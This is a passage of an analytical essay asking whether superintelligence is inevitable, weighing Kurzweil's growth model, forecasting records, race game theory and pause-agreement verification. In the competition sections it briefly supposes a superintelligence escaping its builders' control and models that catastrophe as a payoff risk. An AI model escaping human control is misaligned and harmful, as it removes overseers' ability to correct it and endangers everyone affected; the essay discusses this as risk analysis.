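Suppose that spending is constant and that knowledge doubles every year. Ten years bring ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain. If people halve N, the equation makes the doubling time two years, so the same ten years bring only five doublings and a 32-fold gain. The 1,024-fold gain then takes twenty years. Other spending paths, all starting from the same point, give very different results:

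| Spending on computation | Doublings in ten years | Gain in knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 21.6 | 3.3 million-fold |
| Stays constant | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| Drops to half, then stays constant | 5 | 32-fold |
| Halves every year | 1.4 | 2.7-fold |
| Stops | 0 | none |

In Kurzweil's own model, cutting spending to a lower but steady level delays superintelligence without preventing it, because total spending still grows without limit and knowledge eventually reaches any given level. If spending halves every year, however, the total over all future time is finite, and knowledge never rises above about 2.7 times its starting level. People can therefore prevent superintelligence in the model by reducing spending fast enough that the total never reaches the amount superintelligence requires. To conclude that superintelligence is inevitable, Kurzweil would need a further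 premise about politics and economics, namely that total spending will pass that amount under every course people could actually follow. That premise may be true, but it is not part of his model.

Kurzweil would reply that history has already tested whether the trend can be stopped, since wars and the Great Depression barely changed his growth curves. In the 2005 appendix he adds that after each recession the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. This is good evidence that accidents do not interrupt the trend for long, but poor evidence about deliberate restraint, because the Depression reduced what people could afford without making them want calculating machines any less. War tends to increase the demand. Kurzweil's own examples of early machines include one that processed the 1890 American census, one that broke German codes and several that guided space launches. Governments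 paid for all of them because they wanted the results. In the twentieth century there was no worldwide attempt to stop computers from improving, so its growth curves cannot show how such an attempt would go.

Spending has mattered at least as much as cheaper computing in recent AI. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the computation used to train notable AI models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, based on a database kept by the research nonprofit Epoch AI. Even if the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every year, the pace Kurzweil gave for 2001, developers would have had to more than double their spending on training each year. The growth therefore depended partly on people approving larger budgets.

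### The chain of S-curves

Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, and then slow again as the technology nears its limits. He predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

In his account, new methods of computing keep replacing old ones. Electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, relays to vacuum tubes, vacuum tubes to transistors, and transistors to integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes. Each new method starts its own S-curve as the old one flattens, and a series of S-curves with ever higher ceilings can look like a single exponential.

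This is also his answer to people who say that every exponential runs out of resources, as rabbits did after they multiplied across Australia. He thinks technology has two resources that are "relatively unbounded": the growing stock of tools carried over from each stage to the next, and the variety that comes from human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy limit how much computation is possible, but does not expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

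The chain of technologies explains why progress in computing could continue after Moore's law ends, and critics who attacked only Moore's law have given it too little credit. But four successions in one industry show only that a replacement arrived in time on four occasions. Somebody also has to pay to develop each replacement, so the chain depends on N just as a single technology does.

### Selected points and hidden ceilings

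The data behind Kurzweil's curve are open to question. He calls his 49 machines "famous", and machines often become famous because they outperform their rivals, so the list tracks the best computers of each period rather than the typical ones. He also changes what he measures from 2000 onwards. His projections assume the simple calculations that imitate connections between neurons, which he says cost at least a hundred times less than conventional ones. He estimates that this brings his dates forward by about six years.

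These choices affect the dates more than they affect the trend. Kurzweil's fitted formula implies that the calculations per second that $1,000 could buy rose more than a hundred trillion-fold between 1900 and 2000. No selection of machines could produce a rise that large unless computers had improved enormously.

The objection is stronger against his larger law, which covers all technology and the whole history of life. The wheel and the World Wide Web can't be compared in a common unit, so a historian who claims that progress is accelerating has to decide which events count. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe an early example of such a claim. The American historian Henry Adams noticed how quickly coal extraction was doubling, turned this into a "Law of Acceleration", and extended it to human thought. In 1909 he wrongly predicted that progress would resemble "a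 straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The forecaster Theodore Modis, who supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that Kurzweil's curve is the wrong shape. He says anything subject to competition has a natural limit, so Kurzweil may be looking at the middle of one very long S-curve. Past data cannot easily settle this, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. An S-curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling is only ten per cent below the exponential it started out following. Kurzweil replied that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take.

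Modis himself has had trouble predicting where growth will stop. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, though he presented the figure as notional. About 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet, according to Fisher and Severini. The general shape of growth curves is not a good enough reason to tell policymakers that AI will soon hit a natural limit.

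In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which Fisher and Severini cite, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity halves roughly every thirteen years across the economy. Kurzweil's equation assumes the opposite, that each unit of money spent on computation adds more to knowledge as knowledge grows. If Bloom and colleagues are right about computing, spending would have to keep rising to maintain exponential growth. Sceptics usually cite this finding to argue that superintelligence is unlikely, but it also means that the trend depends more on decisions about spending than Kurzweil's model implies.

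### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil acknowledged that faster computers are not automatically more intelligent, calling hardware capacity "a necessary but not sufficient condition". AI companies have developed the software that was also needed, without the brain map he expected. They train large models to predict text (pretraining), then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well.

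AI software has improved so much that computing power alone is now a poor guide to what a model can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, attributes the recent growth in capabilities more to algorithmic progress (methods that need less computation for the same result) than to computing power. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The highest estimate of training computation in Epoch AI's database, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about nine times that figure.

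Kaplan also compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a plot of the loss alone would not have shown the improvement.

Algorithmic progress gives determinists some support, because it might be much harder to stop than progress that comes from bigger machines. Governments can find and count data centres, but they cannot confiscate an idea. Barnett (2025) provides some empirical evidence for this argument in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, estimated how much computation each had taken to develop, and concluded that caps on computing power alone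 were unlikely to slow such innovation dramatically.

But researchers have to test algorithmic ideas, and tests cost money. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the computing power available for experiments raised to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, halving the computing power for experiments would cut the speed by about 27 per cent, and removing nine-tenths would cut it by about 65 per cent. These large reductions would not halt progress, which is consistent with Barnett's doubts about relying on a single kind of cap. A limit that also covered labour would slow progress further.

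Some of what people call algorithmic progress also comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one public training method and one public body of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and compared their scores. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. The models were far smaller than those of leading laboratories, so the ratio may not hold for the largest ones. If it does, much of the recent gain came from collecting and filtering text, which companies choose to fund just as they choose to buy chips.

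AI development would be harder to restrain if AI systems did the research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that computing power also speeds up the work.

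If machines did nearly all the research, progress might accelerate even on a fixed stock of computers. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considered an equation for such acceleration, in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its square, and showed that it reaches infinity at a finite date. He rejected it because matter and energy are finite. Researchers still dispute how close real progress could come to this. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that many algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs. This should slow an explosion without new hardware, but he guesses that the effect is small.

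An explosion of this kind would weaken the link between progress and new spending. N would still matter, since a constant N is very different from an N of zero and the machines doing the research would still need chips and electricity. But people would have much less time to act.

### The forecasting record

Kurzweil's critics have often expected AI to disappoint. An argument against inevitability that relied on this expectation would now be very weak, because most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

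In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions, including his own. He had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. That August he joined a forecasting panel, where his predictions were bolder than most, but several were still far too low.

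| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
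| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting political events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd found that events they predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought far too fast, has been fairly accurate. Events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the speed it described, and the leading company's revenue has exceeded the scenario's figure.

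Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand published AI researchers was that AI would solve one of the most important unsolved problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026, AI appears to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. By October, he writes, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

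He says he erred partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress of 2024 would last or fall back to the older average, so he often forecast something halfway between. He also misread test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, so a score that looks negligible may be only a few steps from a good one. Kurzweil had warned about this mistake in 2001, when he wrote that people see a short stretch of an exponential curve as a straight line.

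The record therefore supports Kurzweil's advice to take exponential trends seriously, but it gives less support to the idea that one law sets their pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, studied figures that OpenAI had published for thirteen of its models. On a logarithmic scale, the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast, although general measures of capability did not show a matching acceleration. Extending the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later fall in error, and nothing in that trend indicated when the pace would change.

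Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on total economic output and employment by now. How fast AI gains abilities is evidently a poor guide to how fast those abilities change the economy, as Max More argued against Kurzweil in 2002.

### A dispute about history?

In a paper published in January 2025, before nearly all of this happened, Fisher and Severini argued that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mainly about the history of technology and only secondarily about the machines. They called people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and divided them into a strong camp that thinks it inevitable and a weak camp that thinks it probable. This division closely matches the one between inevitability claims and conditional forecasts.

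In their view, three questions separate transformationalists from sceptics: whether non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether we could recognise it; how far ahead, and from how much history, anyone can sensibly predict; and whether innovations will outrun the bottlenecks that hold them back. They held that scientific proof could not settle any of the three.

Events since then have gone against the strongest version of this argument. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom they quote, had argued that models trained on human behaviour would not do better than humans. A model that solves a problem mathematicians have failed to solve for generations has done better than humans at that task. Test scores do not refute philosophers such as John Searle, who doubted that a computer could really understand anything. But a forecast of superintelligence, as usually defined, concerns performance,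 so it does not depend on whether computers understand. The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Innovation has clearly overcome them within AI research, but the small effect on output and employment suggests that they still hold in the wider economy.

Fisher and Severini remain persuasive on time frames. Eighteen months of rapid progress cannot show that a curve will continue for decades, let alone confirm a law that Kurzweil extends back to the beginning of the universe. Todd's account of his own mistakes also supports their case. He knew a great deal about the technology, but his choice between two readings of its recent past misled him.

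They also find that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, explains exponential growth in two ways in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He sometimes writes as if it were a property of technology itself, and at other times attributes it to demand, falling costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Only the first explanation is nomological in Bimber's sense. The second may be the better explanation, but it makes growth depend on conditions that people could change, at least in principle. It is also easier to test, because one can examine what happens to development when demand or incentives change.

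### What an accurate forecast leaves open

Suppose an engineer predicts that a reservoir will be empty in ninety days if the pumps keep running at their current rate, and for sixty days the water falls exactly as she predicted. Her record is a strong reason to trust the rest of her forecast, but it gives no reason to think that nobody can turn the pumps off.

The predictions Todd scored are like the engineer's. People made them, and events confirmed or overtook them, while no international agreement limited AI development. To learn how likely superintelligence would be under a different policy, we would need evidence from attempts at a similar policy, or a good argument about what would happen if one were tried.

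A determinist might answer that a trend can be evidence of its own robustness. If computing kept improving at the same rate through wars and depressions, we would start to suspect that the trend didn't depend on the human efforts those events disrupted. This is a fair argument, and the best use Kurzweil can make of the wars and depressions on his charts. Its strength depends on how closely those shocks resemble a policy to prevent superintelligence. A disruption to part of the work shows little about what would happen if all of it were ordered to stop.

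Accurate forecasts also show how much time is left. If the pumps take forty days to shut down and the reservoir will be empty in thirty, the operators can no longer save it, although they could have two weeks earlier. Superintelligence might become unavoidable in the same way if it were three years away and any effective treaty needed ten to negotiate and enforce. Todd's findings make this worry more serious, because forecasters who underestimate the pace of progress will also overestimate how long people have to decide. However, this would show only that people had left the decision too late, which is a much narrower conclusion than Kurzweil's. Anyone making this argument would have to defend estimates of both how long a treaty takes and how fast AI is improving.

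Some of the people closest to the trends already treat them as adjustable. Anthropic describes AI systems as "becoming exponentially more powerful" in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that each laboratory commit to "common limits", based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as a basis for such limits but still wants to work on shared measures. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would restrict the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which would directly limit part of N. They define the restricted activities broadly so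 that companies cannot escape the limit by relabelling their work.

None of these proposals shows that restraint would work, since a company can publish a plan and then abandon it. But they do show that people can accept the growth trends, and even help produce them, without concluding that nobody can change them. In Kurzweil's model, too, lower spending means slower progress. Growth curves cannot show whether companies and governments would keep spending down while they feared that a rival might not, because that depends on competition.

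## Does competition make superintelligence impossible to stop?

Superintelligence may be impossible to stop because anyone who holds back alone falls behind. A company loses customers and staff to its rivals, and a country may end up dominated by one that kept going. If everyone reasons this way, somebody builds superintelligence even though many of those involved would prefer that nobody did. Unlike an argument from growth curves, this one applies directly to bans, because it concerns what would happen if someone tried one.

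### Vinge's someone else

Vinge argued that competition would make bans on superintelligence futile. Novelists had imagined laws against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man", but he replied that every advance in automation brings an advantage, "economic, military, even artistic", so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He attributed the singularity to people's "natural competitiveness" and the possibilities inherent in technology.

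This is persuasive if one country bans the research and others do not. But Vinge expected progress to continue even if every government feared the result, which makes it harder to identify the "someone else". A government that expects a machine to end the human era gains nothing by building it first. Vinge needed to add that some governments would ignore their fear once an advantage was within reach, or that companies and private groups would continue in secret. Either might happen, but these are claims about politics and policing that he did not argue for.

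### Dafoe's levels of selection

Allan Dafoe's theory of military-economic adaptationism explains how competition could produce deterministic patterns over centuries even though individuals choose freely. In February 2025 Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, responded to the image of technology as an open door by telling the 80,000 Hours podcast that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

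In his account, any group can ignore a new technology for a while. But if one group uses it to become richer or better armed, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose their resources to it. His main example is Japan, whose rulers gave up firearms for about two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853.

Wars are rare, so a historian studying a single decade will seldom see competitive pressure at work. Dafoe argued that it still affects decisions because people anticipate it. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel to find bad ones without crashing a plane, and a defence ministry can likewise imagine losing a war and buy the new weapon beforehand. He admitted that this creates a methodological problem, since another scholar could attribute the same purchase to an ideology of military greatness.

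The theory predicts that groups will adopt technologies that benefit their users, but people disagree about whether superintelligence is one of these. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe placed environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society can outcompete all its neighbours and still be unable to sustain itself. A superintelligence that escaped control might ruin its builders in a similar way, and might leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

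Dafoe also thinks military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, although he says governments still act out of fear of losing ground to an adversary. When critics object that talk of inevitability deprives citizens of agency, he replies that people who want to shape history need to know where structural forces will resist them, so that they can focus their efforts where the effect will last.

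### The 2025 essay and its exception

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest recent version of the competitive argument in *The future of AI is already written*, which they wrote for Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to "a roaring stream flowing into a valley", which barriers can only delay. Their conclusion is about machines that replace human workers entirely, but if it holds, it should also hold for superintelligence, since machines that far exceed people would be even more valuable.

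Their argument has four main premises:

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies in an order nobody chose, and inventors usually find each one soon after its prerequisites exist.
2. People can restrict a technology when they have a substitute that works about as well at nearly the same price.
3. When a technology has no such substitute and offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, efforts to prevent it fail.
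4. AI that replaces workers is a technology of this kind, and AI that merely assists them cannot match it.

The second premise includes an exception that accounts for an obvious counterexample. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, but Americans could burn coal and gas instead. Barnett and colleagues think the better comparison is nuclear weapons, which have no close conventional substitute and which many countries built despite international efforts to limit their spread. They treat human cloning as a real but weak counterexample, because cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and people have held back for only a generation.

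They defend the fourth premise with the example of cleaning rooms. A worker with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with no workers. They expect the same to be true of almost every job, and say that any country that declines to adopt advanced AI will quickly fall behind.

Drago titled his reply to Barnett and colleagues *Technocalvinism*, after Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He accuses them of narrowing their claim halfway through. At first, he says, they claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the prerequisites exist, but by the end they claim this only of technologies with a decisive advantage. He also thinks the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because if people leave a technology undeveloped, defenders of the claim can always say that its advantage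 must not have been decisive.

That is a fair criticism of how Barnett and colleagues use history, but they could answer it by estimating a technology's advantage before checking whether people managed to stop it. Nearly everyone in this dispute already expects AI's advantage to be enormous. The criticism therefore weakens Barnett and colleagues' historical evidence for the third premise more than their claim that AI is a demanding test of it.

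Drago's better reply is that people can create substitutes. Wind and solar power once cost far more than coal, but governments and investors supported them because they disliked the effects of burning coal, and wind and solar now compete with coal on price. If a technology is easier to restrict when a substitute exists, a government that wants to restrict it can start by funding the substitute.

For AI, Drago suggests systems that are superhuman in one narrow field, and personal assistants loyal to a single user and trained on that user's knowledge. His company, Workshop Labs, builds assistants of this kind, so both sides of this exchange have a commercial interest. He admits that he cannot guarantee the approach will work.

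Drago's comparison with energy has a weakness that he does not discuss. Solar power can replace coal because a kilowatt-hour is the same whatever produced it, but military leaders might want superintelligence precisely because it is good at everything. His evidence that autonomous agents were still poor is also out of date. He cited a description of the agents of 2025 as "slop", but agents have since improved faster than most forecasters expected.

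The comparison to a stream leaves out people's ability to organise. Companies and countries can agree to stop developing superintelligence, and they can send inspectors to check compliance. Humanity coordinates badly at present, but Barnett and colleagues give no reason to think that it always will. Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each party would gain by breaking it.

### A game with two developers

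Suppose two developers, A and B, must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's, and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers hold back, each gets 4, because they avoid a dangerous race and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins but has to live with the danger it created, and the other gets 0.

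Let p be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. On average, holding back gives A

4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

and racing gives A

3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

Holding back is better for A when 4p is greater than p + 2, or when p is above two thirds. If A thinks B is 80 per cent likely to hold back, A should hold back too. At 50 per cent, A should race, even though it would prefer that neither raced.

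This game, which game theorists call a stag hunt or trust dilemma, has two stable outcomes. If both developers hold back, neither gains by switching, and the same is true if both race. Seeing them race would not show that competition had made the race unavoidable, because each would have held back if it had trusted the other to do so.

Now raise the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 5, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting military supremacy. Racing gives A

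5p + 2(1 − p) = 3p + 2

which is greater than 4p for every probability from 0 to 1. Both developers race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

Enforcement can make mutual restraint stable again if the penalty on a lone racer is greater than 1, which lowers its payoff below 4. With a small penalty, holding back still requires a great deal of trust. If the penalty is f, A should hold back when p is above 2/(1 + f), so a penalty of 2 brings the threshold back to two thirds and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 40 per cent. If the penalty also applies when both developers race, any penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice for A, whatever it expects B to do.

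The same developers with the same technology may or may not race, depending on the payoffs, what each expects the other to do, and enforcement. Policy can change all three. Anyone who argues that competition makes superintelligence inevitable therefore has to show that no feasible policy would change them enough to prevent a race.

### Which game are developers playing?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ is a positive number representing the intensity of the rivalry. Because safety work slows capability growth, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and each country ends up doing as little safety work as it can.

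The mathematics is sound, but the security formula has no term for the harm an uncontrolled system would do to the country that built it. The justification for this omission is that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a later one. Many officials may well think this way, but in Bimber's terms that makes the account normative, because it depends on what governments currently care about.

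A philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, includes the missing term. Let W be the value of winning, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the probability that it does. Building superintelligence alone is then worth

(1 − q)W − qD

and the value if nobody builds it is 0. Mutual restraint is stable when building alone is worth less than 0, which happens when

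q > W/(W + D)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable only when the risk of catastrophe exceeds 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

This formula does not include the harm of losing the race, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse a loss would be, the more trust each side needs, because a country that holds back alone risks losing. One reader of the post raised a complication that applies especially to transhumanists. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may expect to die if it is long delayed, and so put a very high value on W.

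Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a more detailed model with two states, one of which may be ahead. They assumed a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the winner had raced, and measured the cost of losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Take two evenly matched states that have little doubt superintelligence is feasible and expect the winner to take everything. The model's formulas then give these results:

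| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause, and each would do so even if the other raced |

An unequal contest is less stable. If the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy, it prefers to pause once the multiple reaches about 1, even if its rival races. The rival, however, will race against a pausing leader until the multiple reaches about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races to try to overtake it. Greater doubt that anyone can build superintelligence, or a smaller advantage for the winner, makes pausing more attractive.

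Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly recognise the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and the international summits held since 2023. These are weak evidence about payoffs, because signing a declaration is much easier for a government than giving up a lead. In their model, a moratorium is a time to maximise safety, after which one of the two states still wins. The model shows that self-interested states might avoid a reckless race, but not that they would give up superintelligence for good.

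People usually call for a race to superintelligence because they believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these beliefs also imply that racing is extremely dangerous. If a rival's success would threaten a state's survival, the state has a strong reason to attack before the rival succeeds. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and that cooperation is achievable.

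Even researchers who assume rivalry have found some room for cooperation. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Root (2026) found that adding cumulative dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines both kinds of dilemma in one model.

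These models cannot be used to determine which game governments are playing, because that depends on quantities nobody has measured, especially the risk of catastrophe and what leaders believe about it. They do show that competition alone does not make a race unavoidable, since leaders must also believe that the prize outweighs the danger.

### Why the payoffs are hard to change

A penalty deters only developers who think they might be caught. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching a lone racer, the penalty has to be greater than 4 to have the same effect as a penalty of just over 1 that is sure to be imposed. Inspectors also have to catch the racer before it builds a superintelligence, because a penalty may have little effect on a developer that already has one.

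The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled two countries that agree to pause, with one six months ahead of the other. If the leader stopped and its rival secretly continued, the rival would need twelve months to catch up. It would take that long because the rival initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less to copy as the gap closes. A country that keeps to the pause therefore has some time to discover the cheating and respond.

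But the time to respond shrinks as the pause goes on. Gan assumed that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret project would move faster the later it began. After two years, the rival would need less than six months to catch up. Deterring cheating then takes more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In his main example, this happens after 18.9 months.

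| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

Gan presents these figures as an illustration, and they depend on payoffs he assumed. If they were roughly right, they would count against the AI Futures Project's plan, which calls for a five-year pause. The agreement expires in his model because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a treaty that also limited this growth should last longer. Limiting it would be a much larger undertaking than pausing the training of new systems, because it would affect chip factories and their ordinary customers.

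The number of developers matters as well. Suppose A has ten rivals, each 90 per cent likely to hold back, and their decisions are independent. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 35 per cent. For that chance to reach two thirds, the threshold in the first game, each rival would have to be about 96 per cent likely to hold back. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect more players to leave less room for a moratorium. They think a model with two states is reasonable for now because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated, but cheaper computing would allow more countries to join the race.

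The difficulty of verifying compliance, the number of developers and falling costs make a better case for inevitability than competitiveness alone, but that case depends on timing. An agreement that might hold among a few states with large, visible data centres might fail twenty years later among dozens of states and many private groups. How long the first agreement could last therefore matters even to those who believe that competition will eventually defeat every agreement.

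### A determinist against the stream

Some determinists accept much of the competitive argument but reject the conclusion Barnett and colleagues draw from it. In *Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist replied that water does run downhill, but much of it is in lakes, clouds and glaciers, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. The Amish still exist despite every economic incentive against them, and Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult.

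The writer mainly argues that someone who correctly predicts an outcome still has reason to care how it comes about. The United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent of Britain, because the empire cost too much to run. But independence came slowly and peacefully in Canada and Australia, while in India it displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

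This writer sees determinism as a reason to worry about AI. If the way a society produces its wealth shapes how its rulers behave, governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may stop treating them well. The writer does not want the United States to stop AI progress unilaterally and thinks the odds of a good future are decent, but argues that faster progress leaves society less time to prepare.

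These examples are stronger evidence against complete determinism than against the competitive argument. The Amish live inside a country that defends them, and they threaten nobody's position. A major power that gave up superintelligence while its rivals built it would be in a very different situation. But the point about independence does apply to superintelligence, because how and when it arrives could matter enormously even if its arrival were certain.

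### Would inevitability excuse someone who speeds it up?

Barnett and colleagues write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of all work or wait for others to begin it. They end by inviting readers to join their company as software engineers and help "accelerate the inevitable." Drago sees a contradiction, since people who truly thought their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. There is no contradiction if recruits can change when automation happens, but then they are responsible for that change.

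Suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive, and that each extra year of preparation lowers the chance that it kills everyone by one percentage point. Someone who brings it forward by a month raises that chance by a twelfth of a percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of nearly seven million lives. But about five million people die every month, and an earlier superintelligence might save some of them. The figure of one percentage point is invented, and a different one could reverse the result. Judging whether to hasten superintelligence requires estimating the harm and benefit of its arriving sooner, which can't be inferred from its inevitability alone.

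Barnett and colleagues briefly offer the right kind of argument when they say that full automation would bring medical cures and great abundance. Drago answers with an earlier article in which Matthew Barnett guessed at a one-in-three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years. Mechanize replies that people could live on investments, welfare and charity. Whether or not that reply is right, the dispute is about whether the outcome would be good, which doesn't depend on whether it is inevitable.

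A more modest excuse is that somebody else would have done the same work at the same time. This is sometimes true, since an engineer whose employer can hire an equally good replacement within a week makes almost no difference by refusing. The excuse is weakest for the people who contribute most, because they are hard to replace. Drago points out that AI companies are desperately short of leading researchers, and that Meta reportedly raised an offer to one of them from a billion dollars to a billion and a half.

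Many people would also say that responsibility does not depend entirely on making a difference. If a guard opens the town gate to an army that would have broken it down by morning, the townspeople lose a night in which some of them could have escaped. But they would think he had betrayed them even if the army had been about to break through that minute. Drago takes a similar view and compares "the incentives made me do it" to "I was just following orders". A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would blame the guard only for the lost night.

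Pressure can be a good excuse when refusing would be ruinous, as when a small country arms itself because its neighbour is about to invade. A company's fear of losing market share is a weaker excuse, and a sought-after researcher who could earn an excellent living elsewhere has no good excuse.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer has a reason to race when there is no enforcement, but also a reason to want enforcement. In the example above, each developer gets 2 from the race and would get 4 if both faced a penalty for racing. A developer that says it races only because its rivals would otherwise win should therefore ask for inspections and penalties that apply to everyone, including itself. If it opposes them, it needs a different justification for racing.

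## Have societies ever turned away from a technology they could have built?

Unlike growth curves and game theory, history shows what people have sometimes done with a valuable technology within reach. Barnett and colleagues think that civilisations develop much the same technologies in much the same order "regardless of what choices we make now." Their critics point to technologies that people ignored, abandoned or banned. Both sides have real cases, but the cases are evidence for different claims. If two people invent the telephone at the same time, the telephone did not depend on either of them, but it might still have depended on governments leaving inventors alone.

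### Inventions made twice

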